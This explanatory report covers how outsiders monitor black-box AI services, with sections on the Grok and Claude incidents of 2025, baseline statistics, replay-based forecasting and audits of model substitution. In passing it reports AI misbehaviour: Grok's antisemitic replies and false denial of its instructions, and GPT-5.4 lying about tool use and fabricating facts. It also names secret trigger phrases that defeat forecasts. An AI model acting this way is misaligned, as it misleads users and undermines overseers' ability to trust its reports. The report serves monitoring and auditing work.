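# Monitoring black-box AI systems before and after release

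## What a black-box AI system is and why its behaviour changes

A black-box AI system is one that people can use but cannot inspect. They send it an input, usually text, and read the output. The provider is the company that serves the model to users, whether or not it also trained the model. It keeps everything else on its own machines and can change any of it at any time. Most people and institutions that depend on AI have only this kind of access, including deployers, the organisations that build a provider's model into their own product or work. Monitoring a black-box system means measuring what it does before release, measuring it again afterwards, and working out whether any difference matters.

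Calling a black-box AI system a "model" is misleading because the model works with many other components to produce each answer. The best-known failures of Grok and Claude in 2025 both began in those other components.

### The layers of a served system

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses its weights, billions of numbers fixed in training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A commercial service adds several other layers around this process.

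| Layer | What it does | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn text into probabilities for the next token | Nothing, unless someone has published the weights |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
| Safety filters | Check requests and answers, and block or weaken some of them | A refusal notice, if the provider chooses to show one |
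| Request routing | Sends each request to one of many servers | Nothing |
| Inference software | Runs the calculation and picks the tokens | A few settings, if the provider offers them |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Nothing |

An endpoint is the network address at which a provider serves one named model. Many providers also offer snapshots, which are fixed, named versions that they say will not change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that developers rely on this promise to keep their applications working and researchers rely on it to repeat their experiments, while regulators check a system once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same one.

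A filter can be the hardest layer to notice. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests about developing frontier language models and made the answers less effective, without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, noted that the policy was in the model's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

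### Three levels of access

With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, usually log probabilities. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a possible next token. With white-box access, a person can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity.

Most API endpoints don't offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got logprobs from 164 of the 710 that answered, or 23%. Those 164 gave logprobs for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. White-box access can also mislead. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it, but a given provider may be running something different under the same name.

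### Why identical requests get different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the first token approaches 100%, so a tester who sets the temperature to zero might expect the same question to always get the same answer.

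A model can give different answers to the same prompt because its token scores vary slightly between requests. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Computers round their sums, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and that order can change with the batch. Successive requests may also run on different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the returned logprobs varied around a stable average. Such variation usually makes no difference, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one different token may lead to a very different answer.

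So one changed answer is very weak evidence that the system has changed. A tester has to compare many answers with many earlier ones, and can still raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false positive) or miss a real change. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. Demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces false positives but also reduces power, unless the tester sends more requests. This trade-off matters in continuous monitoring because a test with a false positive rate of 1%, run every hour, produces about 88 false alarms a year.

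### What makes the system itself change

Providers retrain models to add abilities or to block newly discovered ways round their safety rules. They may also compress the weights, most often by quantization, which stores each number with less precision so that the model costs less to run. They can also edit the prompt, which needs no training and can reach every user at once. Behaviour can also change because of new chips, new versions of the software that drives them, compiler settings, and routing rules that send requests to the wrong place. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these changes alike for detection, which seems right from the user's side because any of them can break an application. A change that the provider does not tell users about is a silent change.

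A system's behaviour can also shift when the provider changes nothing. A tutoring service that opens to younger pupils will receive different questions, so its share of good answers will change too. Change over time in a system's behaviour or its inputs is usually called drift.

### Three altered prompts: Grok on X, 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (still called xAI in 2025), answers users publicly on the social network X. On three occasions that year, Grok answered those users under modified instructions.

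In February some users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Because xAI left the prompt open to view, they could read the instruction and did not have to infer it from Grok's answers. The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, and that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

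In the second, cruder change, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Users who asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, or what a baseball player had earned, got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the behaviour. CNBC also asked Grok whether it had instructions to promote the claim, and the reply was no, but a model's description of its own instructions is poor evidence of what they are. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI conceded that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

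Less than two months later it happened again, this time by accident. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot began adding abandoned instructions to the model's input. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). None of this required retraining the model. Publishing the intended prompt also gives limited protection against this type of fault, because the published file does not show what other code adds to the model's input.

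Reading the outputs was not enough to find the cause. xAI's engineers ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing or varying instructions, and traced the behaviour to three lines. These told the bot not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep the reply engaging. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews. Outsiders could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, but they could not run those experiments on the live system and have only the company's account of the cause.

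### Three overlapping bugs: Claude, August and September 2025

The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models that summer were harder to notice than Grok's flagrant, public failures, and Anthropic itself took weeks to find them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives their history in unusual detail.

The first bug was in the routing. From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company balanced load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server while the bug lasted.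 The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who landed on a wrong server tended to return to it with each follow-up, so some people had problems consistently while others noticed none.

On August 25, a misconfiguration on servers using Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A few users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

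In the third fault, Claude's software computed token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, moved some operations to 32 bits. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token dropped out altogether. Anthropic had patched one symptom in December 2024. On August 26 its engineers deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the patch, which had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

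Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with a standard load-balancing change. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and rolled back the other two faults between September 2 and 12. It declared the matter resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first bug, in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

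The 16% figure applies to one bug, one model and one hour near the end of the episode. For most of August, the share of requests misrouted was far lower. If requests were independent of one another, an outsider who sent 100 of them to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the month would have had only about a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and would then have had to recognise the answer as worse than usual. In the worst hour, ten requests would have given a chance of over 80%. The chance also depended on the platform. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a careful tester on Vertex could have correctly reported that Sonnet 4 was fine.

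Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the live system, but a similar episode followed in March and April 2026. Changes to Claude Code's default settings, caching and system prompt lowered its quality, and Anthropic again found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public and that its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a prompt change.

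### What monitoring has to cover

The fullest survey of monitoring practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not test any method, and its counts of comments partly reflect who attended.

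Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of an AI system, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in working operation. They divide it into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and gives them high-quality outputs
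- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

Someone with black-box access can do a fair amount about the first and a little about most of the others. They can do hardly anything about large-scale impacts, because these depend on how millions of other people use the system.

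Five challenges apply to all six categories. Trusted methods and tools are lacking, and one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Visibility is poor, because outsiders cannot see into the model and developers may not know how their customers use it. Standards and documentation cannot keep up with the pace of change. Incentives and organisational culture favour speed, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Finally, monitoring takes money, computing power and staff with the right skills. Only the visibility problem is specific to black-box systems, but it makes the others worse, because an outsider has to pay for evidence that the provider may already hold.

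Anyone monitoring a system from outside the provider has three questions to answer. The first is whether it is still the same system. Comparing it with a baseline, the recorded results of the system at a stated time, can answer this at least in part, but finding a change doesn't show whether the change did any harm. The second is whether the system behaves acceptably. This takes a standard as well as a measurement, and a system that never changes can still fail to meet the standard. The third is what happens in real use, which tests can miss. In August 2025, Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect what its users had already noticed, and a list of test questions written before May 14 was unlikely to pair HBO with South Africa.

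## Building a baseline before release

To tell later whether a system has changed, a tester has to be able to repeat today's measurement. That requires a set of tests, a record of how each one ran, and enough answers to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. A provider can do this before releasing the model, and a deployer can do it before moving its product to a new snapshot. An outside tester without early access has to start on release day.

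### What to test

Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as how many programming problems it solves. They are the main subject of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), in which the group of nine countries and the European Union offers guidance to outside evaluators. *Best Practice* suggests adjusting the prompts until the model performs at its best, using separate questions that don't count towards the final score. However, prompts tuned to one model may suit its successor badly and make it look worse than it is, so a tester who wants a baseline for tracking changes also needs a fixed set of prompts.

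Tests of undesired behaviour measure how often a system does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a crime or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Each behaviour needs its own score, because an average can hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained (fine-tuned) a small open model on examples of harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run, the average score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the score for turning down unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points.

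Product tests send requests through the whole product, including the system prompt, filters and tools. Grok's three failures in 2025 all came from its instructions, so testing the model alone would not have caught them. People can also notice problems that automatic scores miss. NIST's ARIA pilot programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

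### What to store

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Provider, endpoint, model name and snapshot, time of each request |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits, safeguards on or off |
| Inputs | Full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, and any tools or documents |
| Outputs | Every answer in full, including refusals, errors and blanks |
| Repeats | Number of answers per prompt, and which answers share a prompt |
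| Grading | Rules, exact version of the grader, its full output, and its rate of agreement with people |
| Code | Exact version of the test software |

Most of these items are in the International Network's guidance, which warns that without them old logs may be impossible to interpret.

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering, and users can often shorten or switch off this stage. A baseline for such a model should include tests with reasoning on and off, if the provider offers both, because the results can differ. In Kaplan's tests, Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest about 95% of the time with reasoning on and 85% with it off. Testing only with reasoning on can also miss a change in the model. Kaplan trained one version on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only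 on correct answers. The two were indistinguishable with reasoning on, but the first scored 30 points lower with it off.

Full outputs are worth keeping because graders change too, and old results can't be regraded from scores alone. In large tests the grader is usually another language model, which its provider can update. OpenAI changed its graders after publishing the GPT-5 system card, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had to recompute GPT-5's failure rates before comparing them with those of later models.

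A grader can make random errors or be consistently biased. Random errors add noise, which a tester can measure by grading the same answers twice. Kaplan's grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time and accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better grader. Most of a consistent bias cancels out when comparing two versions, because a lenient grader is lenient about both. This holds only if the same grader marks both versions and can notice the kind of change made between them.

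The last step is a null test, running everything twice on the unchanged system. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. Scores for self-interest typically differed by about 3 points between runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. Readings also varied by up to 3 points between servers running the same model, so a null test over several days is safer than two runs in one afternoon.

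### How many answers a comparison needs

The same model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models, as the paper introducing *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, points out. The tester should therefore decide in advance how small a change the test has to detect. For a test that each answer passes or fails, the number of independent answers needed in each run is approximately

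$$n = \frac{2(z_a+z_b)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the pass rate and *d* is the change to detect. The two *z* values set the risk of a false alarm and the risk of missing a real change. At 5% significance (counting changes in either direction) and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Each answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula makes *d* equal to 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors of the difference between the two runs.

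Suppose a system passes 90% of the time and the tester wants to detect a drop of two percentage points:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}500$$

Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 3,500 independent answers in each run, or 7,000 in all. This estimate is slightly low because results vary more at a pass rate of 88% than at 90%. Allowing for that raises it to about 3,800 per run. Detecting a one-point drop would take four times as many answers. Small tests can miss very large changes. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points.

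Reusing the same prompts in both runs can reduce the number. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this paired comparison:

$$n = \frac{(z_a+z_b)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{d^2}$$

Now *n* is the number of prompts, and *ω*² is the variance across prompts of the true change in the chance of passing. For each run, *σ*² is the average variance among answers to the same prompt, and *K* is the number of answers per prompt.

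How many prompts pairing saves depends on how much they differ in difficulty. If every prompt had exactly a 90% chance of a pass, pairing would save nothing. If an unchanged system always passed the same nine prompts in ten, a different result on any prompt would reveal a change. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the paired variance is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), half the unpaired figure. Halving the variance would cut the example to about 1,800 prompts.

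Averaging several answers per prompt makes even smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with pass rates near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Ten answers to one prompt give less information about the overall pass rate than ten answers to different prompts, because they share that prompt's difficulty. If the prompt is unusually easy, all ten will probably pass. Miller works through a test in which the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts. By that arithmetic, ten answers to one prompt give as much information about the overall pass rate as 2.5 answers to different prompts, and no number of repeats gives more than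 three answers to different prompts would. A tester who treated all ten as independent would report an error bar half its true size. Repeats are more informative in a paired comparison, because much of the difference in difficulty between prompts cancels, though the result may still not apply to other prompts.

Related prompts can make the standard error look too small. When several questions in a reading test shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and treated them as a single unit. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since the test would then measure how the system behaves at a temperature its users may never encounter.

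### Replaying real conversations

Better statistics cannot fix unrealistic prompts. Rao and colleagues note that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that can't reproduce the dynamics of real use. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI replays its users' conversations through an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and an automatic grader checks it for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The researchers use the share of replies that show each behaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release, then check the forecast against real conversations. Because the prompts come from real users, the model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

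They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some were much further out, as these rates per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 show:

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
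|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that the old rate would continue would have been much closer. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay showed no significant advantage over that assumption (p = 0.66).

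The replay did better where behaviour changed a lot. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts gave the correct direction for 7 of the 13, though three of its six misses were ties in which neither model failed. These results are encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much, so they show how useful the method could be more than how far to trust a particular forecast.

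The timing of the forecasts matters too. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the method and revised the forecasts. They later found that they had entered the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made their method appear to do better than the old rates, and correcting it removed that lead.

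To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the replay errors was software that differed from the live service, and they say they have since fixed the mismatch.

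Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests, and an unreleased model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked a third model to pick out the real session from a real and a simulated one. When the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and other records, the third model chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that material, the figure was 11.6%. The 49.5% result is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, although a better detector might still find differences.

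Outsiders can try a weaker version of this with public conversations. WildChat contains a million of them, collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues' estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for the six behaviours most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools. Hiding the model's private reasoning from the grader, as an outsider would have to, increased the average error only somewhat. WildChat is therefore a reasonable starting point for testing a chatbot but a poor one for testing an agent.

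### Running beside the live system, then releasing in stages

A provider or deployer can also run a shadow test, which copies live requests to a candidate system while users see only the current system's answers. Shadow testing uses current requests and servers, so it avoids some of the errors of a replay. However, the user's next message still responds to the current system's answer, and the candidate can't be allowed to send emails or change records. A deployer needs access to both model snapshots at once, so it has to finish the comparison before the provider retires the older one.

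In a staged release, a small random share of users gets the candidate first, and the share grows if results are acceptable. This is the first chance to see how people react to the new system. Large drops in quality show up quickly, but rare behaviours take longer to detect. To detect a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, at the same significance and power as before, each group needs about 235,000 conversations. A service with ten million conversations a day that gave 1% of them to the candidate would need two to three days to collect that many for the candidate group, and would have to grade all of them.

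A team should set the withdrawal rule before any user gets the candidate. The rule should specify the measurements, the size of change that triggers a return to the old version, and the person who can order it. The old version must stay ready to run. Checking results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so a team that plans five checks might use a 1% significance threshold at each to keep the total risk below about 5%. For dangerous behaviour, withdrawing after a single confirmed case may make more sense than waiting for statistical significance. Infrastructure changes need the same caution as new models, since a routine load-balancing change made Claude's routing fault much worse in August 2025.

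### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 independent answers, its true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would produce about 30,000 cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to estimate such risks from much smaller tests.

Their method starts with what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that one particular query produces the behaviour. A query that fails to get dangerous instructions today may succeed once in 10,000 tries, and a large deployment will contain queries with higher chances than any in the test. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line:

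$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here *ψₙ* is the score that only one query in *n* reaches. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger *n*. Suppose the top query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of success and the top query in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. A line through those two points predicts about 0.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 2% for the top query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a forecast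 can distinguish a risk that will almost certainly appear in a week from one that probably won't.

Most of these experiments relied on log probabilities, which many endpoints don't provide. With black-box access, a tester has to estimate each probability by repeating the query many times. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries and at least 100 answers to each, for a total of at least a million answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

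The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they learn what works and adapt, as do ordinary users when they find new uses for a model. The method also assumes that the highest scores continue along the line, which is based on only ten points. A secret phrase that switches on a behaviour would break the pattern completely, because queries without the phrase contain no evidence of that behaviour.

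### What outside testers do before release

Some companies let governments test models before release. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. NIST also has a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, so that developers cannot train the models on the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme initially covers models that handle images as well as text.

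The International Network advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs before the full test, read the transcripts for errors and cheating, and compare early scores with published ones in case the provider is serving a degraded version. Software can collect thousands of answers quickly, but skilled people need much longer to check the grader and read strange transcripts. The guidance does not specify which steps evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

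When testing is voluntary, the company decides how much time testers get. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that there is also no accepted standard for a rigorous audit. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of internal risk teams. The evaluators could then avoid being limited to a short testing period before each release. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff would find it harder to criticise them.

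## Testing from outside whether a served model has changed

To check whether a provider has changed a model, outside testers usually run a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. They compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier outputs or with those of a trusted copy of the model, such as published weights that the tester runs on a rented machine.

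Comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones shows whether it has changed, but not whether the provider served the wrong model from the start. A comparison with a trusted copy of the intended model can detect that, but the public has no copies of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

In both cases the tester starts by assuming that there is no difference. For every prompt *x* in the test, each possible answer *y* has the same probability under the reference *P* as under the endpoint *Q*:

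$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

The tester measures the gap between the two sets of answers, then works out how large a gap chance alone would produce. One way to do this is a permutation test, in which the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, measures the gap between the groups, and repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence of a difference.

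Running an ordinary benchmark repeatedly is simpler but expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, DailyBench tested five models four times a day but closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks can also miss changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that such audits usually set short questions and take only the model's most likely answer, while many users want long answers and sample them at higher temperatures.

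### Comparing answers in pairs

Gao and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If two systems are the same, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as two answers from a single system resemble each other. If the systems differ, the mixed pairs will usually match less well. Let *k* be a score for how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Then

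$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = E[k(y_P, y_P')] + E[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2E[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where *E* means the average over pairs of answers.

Suppose a system answers a one-word question with "red" or "blue" equally often, and *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two of its answers match 50% of the time. After an update, the system always answers "red". Two new answers now always match, while an old answer and a new one match 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without the update, it would have been 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

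Llama 3 chooses from 128,256 possible tokens at each step, so two 50-token answers almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The resulting maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it misses changes that only affect which tokens appear together. For example, the MMD is zero between a system that alternates between "red car" and "blue van" and one that alternates between "red van" and "blue car". In practice, though, the changes providers are likely to make tend to alter those frequencies.

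The researchers tested the method on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each. When they compared tokens, the method had a median power of 77.4% against versions they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise the text). Many APIs return only text, so an outside tester has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version detected 4-bit quantization every time but 8-bit quantization only 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false positive rate. It always detected a model from another family, and it detected the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of tests.

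In the summer of 2024, researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints where nine providers served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights Meta had published. Running a model at 16-bit precision is common, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four and two of Groq's. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, as their paper discloses. Each audit cost less than $1.

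Some of the gaps were large. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity could still have been serving the right model, because its answers appeared less varied than those from Meta's weights, and a different sampling setting could cause that.

### Ranking one answer among many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The prompts can be ordinary user messages, which makes the test harder for a provider to recognise, but the tester has to run a trusted copy of the model and generate 100 local answers per prompt.

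The tester scores each answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens its tokens appear, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the two systems are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the API is serving something else, the ranks tend to cluster, which the tester measures with a standard test (Cramér–von Mises).

With 100 API calls per test, this method was better than MMD at detecting 4-bit versions of three small models. Neither method could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral. On live services, both methods detected differences between the original Llama 3.2 3B and the versions served by two providers.

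The MMD test and the rank test disagreed about a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face. MMD rejected it in every trial, while the rank test rejected it in only 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD rejection rate fell to 21%. The missing space was a real difference, but few users would care about it.

### Auditing resellers

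With closed models, testers can use the provider's official endpoint in place of a trusted copy to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial relays, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 research papers. Many of the papers' authors worked in places where the official services are unavailable, such as China.

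Zhang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints from three of these relays. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to set questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially from the official versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the relays. The researchers say a lower score shows that the relay doesn't reproduce the official service, while a match with another model's fingerprint supports but doesn't prove that the relay swapped models. They chose the three relays partly for their popularity and don't extend the results to the other 14.

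By October 2026, this kind of check cost a few cents at most. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have strong and distinctive preferences even when asked to choose at random. The tester sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official endpoint. A chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt, and the researchers combine the five so that one very small value can determine the result.

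They tried this on 16 recent models, substituting each one for each of the others. For the four models they studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 to collect the reference answers. In simulations, they could also use the same data to identify the substitute, if it was one of the models on file, and to estimate the share of requests it handled.

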